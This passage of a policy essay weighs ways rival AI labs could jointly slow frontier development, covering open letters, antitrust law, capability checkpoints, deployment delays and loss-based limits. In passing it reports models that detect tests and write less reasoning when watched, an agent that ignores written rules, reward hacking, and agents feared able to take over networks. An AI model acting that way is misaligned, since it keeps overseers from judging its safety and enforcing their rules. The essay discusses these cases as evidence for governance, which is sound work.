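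Some harms from faster research give nobody a legal claim. The volunteers who rushed to patch PHP could hardly sue an AI company for helping to find a real flaw. A programmer who loses a job because models improved too quickly has no case against the lab that improved them.

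## Can rival labs be brought to slow down together?

Taxes, lawsuits and insurance premiums would act on each lab separately. Many people who work at the labs want a way for all the labs to slow down at once, so that a careful lab doesn't fall behind its rivals.

### What the labs asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, across labs rather than at one. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*,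 2026), 267 of the signatures are anonymous.

Dario Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a rough count from that evening, which showed that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked his rivals' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

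Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "They could just stop." In the race models, a lab might not stop because stopping alone would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse. The signatories wanted governments to help solve that problem. Sinofsky still has a point about precautions that would barely slow a lab down, such as reporting a break-in promptly.

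Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wanted labs to start slowing down. He cited the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

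His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading lab gives independent evaluators the access of an employee, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes the checkpoints he has in mind. Once a model could escape from ordinary containment, for example, its lab would need certification before going further.
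3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them while labs waited to build stronger ones.

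Altman agreed almost at once and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. But if labs held back only their releases, their agents could keep building better models in private.

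### Washington and Beijing

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead in AI.

The reaction from China was also negative. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, saw an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China.

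If Chinese labs don't slow down, whether American labs can safely do so depends on how far ahead they are. Suppose they lead by nine months and pacing sets them back three months of progress a year. Chinese labs that kept their present speed would need three years to catch up, and probably longer, because they would have less American work to copy. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up in nine months. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

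The New Indian Express applies a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the case most like Amodei's picture of China, the leader is willing to pause but the country behind would use the pause to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the model implies that this situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that reducing its supply of chips does not end it. The earlier two-lab game has a similar result. A lab there would hold back, whatever its rival did, if it expected a catastrophe to cost it more than $900 billion instead of $600 billion. That would be a reason to share evidence about accidents with Beijing, and the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But a lab in that game would also not race if it had less than a two-thirds chance of winning against a paused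 rival, so chip controls might help if they were severe enough.

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. They agreed to meet regularly about standards and to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee it all, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, explains that supervisors inside banks have an effect because the government can punish the bank, and that such arrangements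 lack this threat.

### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Competitors who agree to produce less usually want to charge more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that pacing AI development would enrich Anthropic and other big labs, because they could afford to comply with rules that would stifle newcomers. Suppose certifying a model cost $20 million. That would be 0.2% of the budget for a lab spending $10 billion on the model, but 20% for a startup spending $100 million. Legislators could avoid most of this harm by exempting models much less capable than the best ones.

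The labs would gain from a joint slowdown, as in the two-lab game. But a cartel and a sincere safety agreement would both raise their profits, so higher profits would not show which one the labs had made. The terms are better evidence. Labs that wanted to exploit their customers would need to restrict prices, existing products or new entrants. They would gain much less market power from a rule that limited only their internal research and left them competing to sell the models they already had.

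The economist Alex Tabarrok has also defended the labs, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public. His argument is weaker because Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress confidentially until someone leaked it.

American antitrust law makes even a sincere agreement to slow down risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could count as one because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing products.

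Felstead applies the law to a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
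- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failure still stops another lab's work.
- If the labs sign a pact with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

A promise to stop, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties would all make a pause more likely to hold. They would also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

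The labs might not be able to defend themselves in court by arguing that competition had become too dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to protect the public. A court could see AI catastrophes differently, since most victims would have had no dealings with the labs. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state lawsuits that a friendly federal government could not prevent.

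Labs can adopt and publish their own limits, or comply with a law that applies to all of them, without antitrust risk. Amodei has asked the government for an antitrust exemption. Felstead thinks a law requiring labs to stop at specified thresholds would be cleaner, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy, but he thinks such a law is unlikely soon. When he wrote in June, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were reconsidering their guidance on cooperation between competitors. They could at least use new guidance to say which safety agreements they would weigh on their merits.

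### Checkpoints, research limits and delays

A law could slow labs in several ways, which would change their incentives differently.

| Rule | What changes for a lab | What someone outside must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoints | It needs better safeguards before it can build the next model | What its best internal model can do, and whether the safeguards work |
| Limit on compute for capability research | Safety work no longer takes chips away from the race | What each chip is doing |
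| Delay before a new model may do AI research | A better model is less useful as a research tool | When the model was ready and who used it for what |
| Sharing internal models with rivals | A better model no longer gives its owner a private research tool | That the lab has not kept a better one back |
| Ban on superintelligence | Winning the race is worth less | That nobody is building it in secret |

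**Checkpoints** would give labs a competitive reason to do safety research, because the first lab to prove that its safeguards work could move on first. But checkpoints depend on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra did so about half the time. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A checkpoint would have to put the burden of proof on the lab and treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

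A limit on compute for capability research would remove one reason to neglect safety. At present, a lab that gives chips to its safety team takes them from its next model. Under a limit, a lab that had used its whole allowance could give further chips to safety without slowing its capability research. But someone would have to decide which research counts as safety and which as capability. Anthropic used 6% of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If a lab with the same division relabelled another tenth of its total research and development compute as safety, its reported safety share would rise to 16%, though its work would be the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside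 evaluators monitor such figures, which would make relabelling harder. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits and would let a regulator set the thresholds.

A delay acts directly on the feedback loop. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any significantly more powerful model, with narrow exceptions for safety work. He also wants a regulator to be able to extend the wait. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

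The delay costs more when models are better at research. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model if it uses the current one from the start, and must use the previous one during the delay. If the current model makes research *g* times as fast as the previous one did, then

extra time per model = delay × (1 − 1/*g*)

| How fast research goes with the current model | Time to build the next model, 14-day delay | 90-day delay |
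|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast as before | 122 days | 135 days |
| 2 times | 127 days | 165 days |
| 10 times | 133 days | 201 days |

Anthropic's 14-day rule is therefore mostly a trial of the idea. Even a 90-day rule would slow a lab only modestly while models improve research by 20% at a time. If automation suddenly became much more powerful, the rule would slow the lab more, without anyone having to notice the jump and revise the rule. Each cycle of AI improving AI research would also take at least 90 days, however fast the agents worked.

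The lab could sell its new model during the delay, so customers would lose little. This should make the rule easier for labs to accept than a limit on releases. A lab might still avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more powerful", or by relabelling its research. Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to its author's written instructions for his coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule in capital letters. Software that blocked the new model from research systems, with logs that an evaluator could read, would be harder to get round than a company policy.

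### Making labs share their research tools

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require labs to give their rivals access to the models they use internally, so that a lead in AI becomes less self-reinforcing. Today a lab that builds a better model can use it in private to build the next one. If its rivals got the same model on the same day, the lab would have no better tools than they did.

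Suppose a lab can spend $3 billion on a better research agent. If it keeps the agent to itself, its chance of winning a $100 billion race rises from 50% to 55%, which is worth $5 billion. If it has to share the agent, its rival speeds up by the same amount and its chance stays at 50%, so the $3 billion buys no advantage in the race. The lab might still build the agent to sell to customers or to save on wages, so a sharing rule would weaken the incentive to automate research but not remove it.

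The proposal may speed up progress at first, as its author admits. When the rule takes effect, every lab with a weaker model gets the best one available, before anyone has time to cut investment. The speed-up could also last, as it does in Burtsev's model, where heavy sharing brings superintelligence sooner even though labs put in less effort. Sharing slows the industry only if labs cut their effort much more than Burtsev assumes.

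If labs shared their internal models, rivals would have a strong motive to look for faults and the skill to find them. Musk's suggestion that labs review one another's models before release relies on the same motive. Sharing would also make it harder for one lab to gain lasting power over everyone else. But a dangerous internal model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, would be in use at several companies instead of one. Letting rivals use it only on its owner's servers would reduce the risk of theft, but not the risk that they give it a dangerous task. Labs would also see exactly how far their rivals had got, which can encourage a lab to cut corners on safety when the race is close.

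The rule would be hard to enforce because a lab could share its second-best model and conceal its best. It could also share its best model but keep to itself the software that lets thousands of copies work together. Rivals who suspected this would complain, which would help a regulator somewhat, but proving it would still require an inspector with access to the lab's systems.

Willison (2026) quotes a related idea from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but it would probably just advance more slowly. The second-placed lab could use the top model to overtake the leader slightly, and the old leader would then be free to use both models. Howard does not want to slow AI down, and his idea is more promising as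 a way to keep labs level than as a way to slow them down.

### What should a limit measure?

Limiting progress requires a way to measure it. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express makes a similar point with the history of arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground ones, which they could not. Amodei models a speed limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

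In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a lower loss means that it predicts better. A lab would not go below a given loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Each lab would make its own commitment, so the approach might carry less antitrust risk than a pact, provided that the labs had not secretly agreed to act together.

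Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a lab finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if the lab uses no more chips. However, Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs' loss figures are hard to compare because labs use different data and divide text into pieces differently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit because it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

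| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. If doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, as in the comparison of past models that Cunningham and colleagues used, this gain is like training with 30 times the compute. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

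Such a limit could also make models more dangerous. Labs that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score by any means. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have recently done better on automated tests for misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Larger models are also better at noticing tests, however, which weakens this evidence. Kaplan would combine several checks: benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the lab, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

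His paper weakens the case for limits on the compute in a single training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a common threshold for regulation. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which suggests that the company isn't recommending it only to burden them.

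Algorithms that become three times as efficient every year would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years. A limit on all of a lab's research compute would be harder to escape, because it would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and the agents themselves. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The evidence against using the size of one training run as a measure of danger is much stronger than the evidence against limiting total compute.

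### Banning the last step

More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed capping how far AI may surpass people and raising the cap as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that they did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no people involved.

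A ban doesn't need to be perfect to change a lab's decision. In the two-lab game, the winner could not openly sell an illegal system, so it might keep only part of the $100 billion prize. If it could keep less than about $67 billion, each lab would do best to hold back whatever the other did. The ban would deter a profit-seeking company far more than it would deter one whose leaders believed that the winner would decide humanity's future. It would not restrain a foreign lab unless that lab's government adopted a similar law.

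Superintelligence is hard to define precisely enough for a court, and finding the boundary by crossing it could be dangerous. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement seems easier to write, but a lab could comply by paying someone to approve the work without understanding it. Legislators would have to require that the person understand what they approve, and an auditor would have to question them to check that they do.
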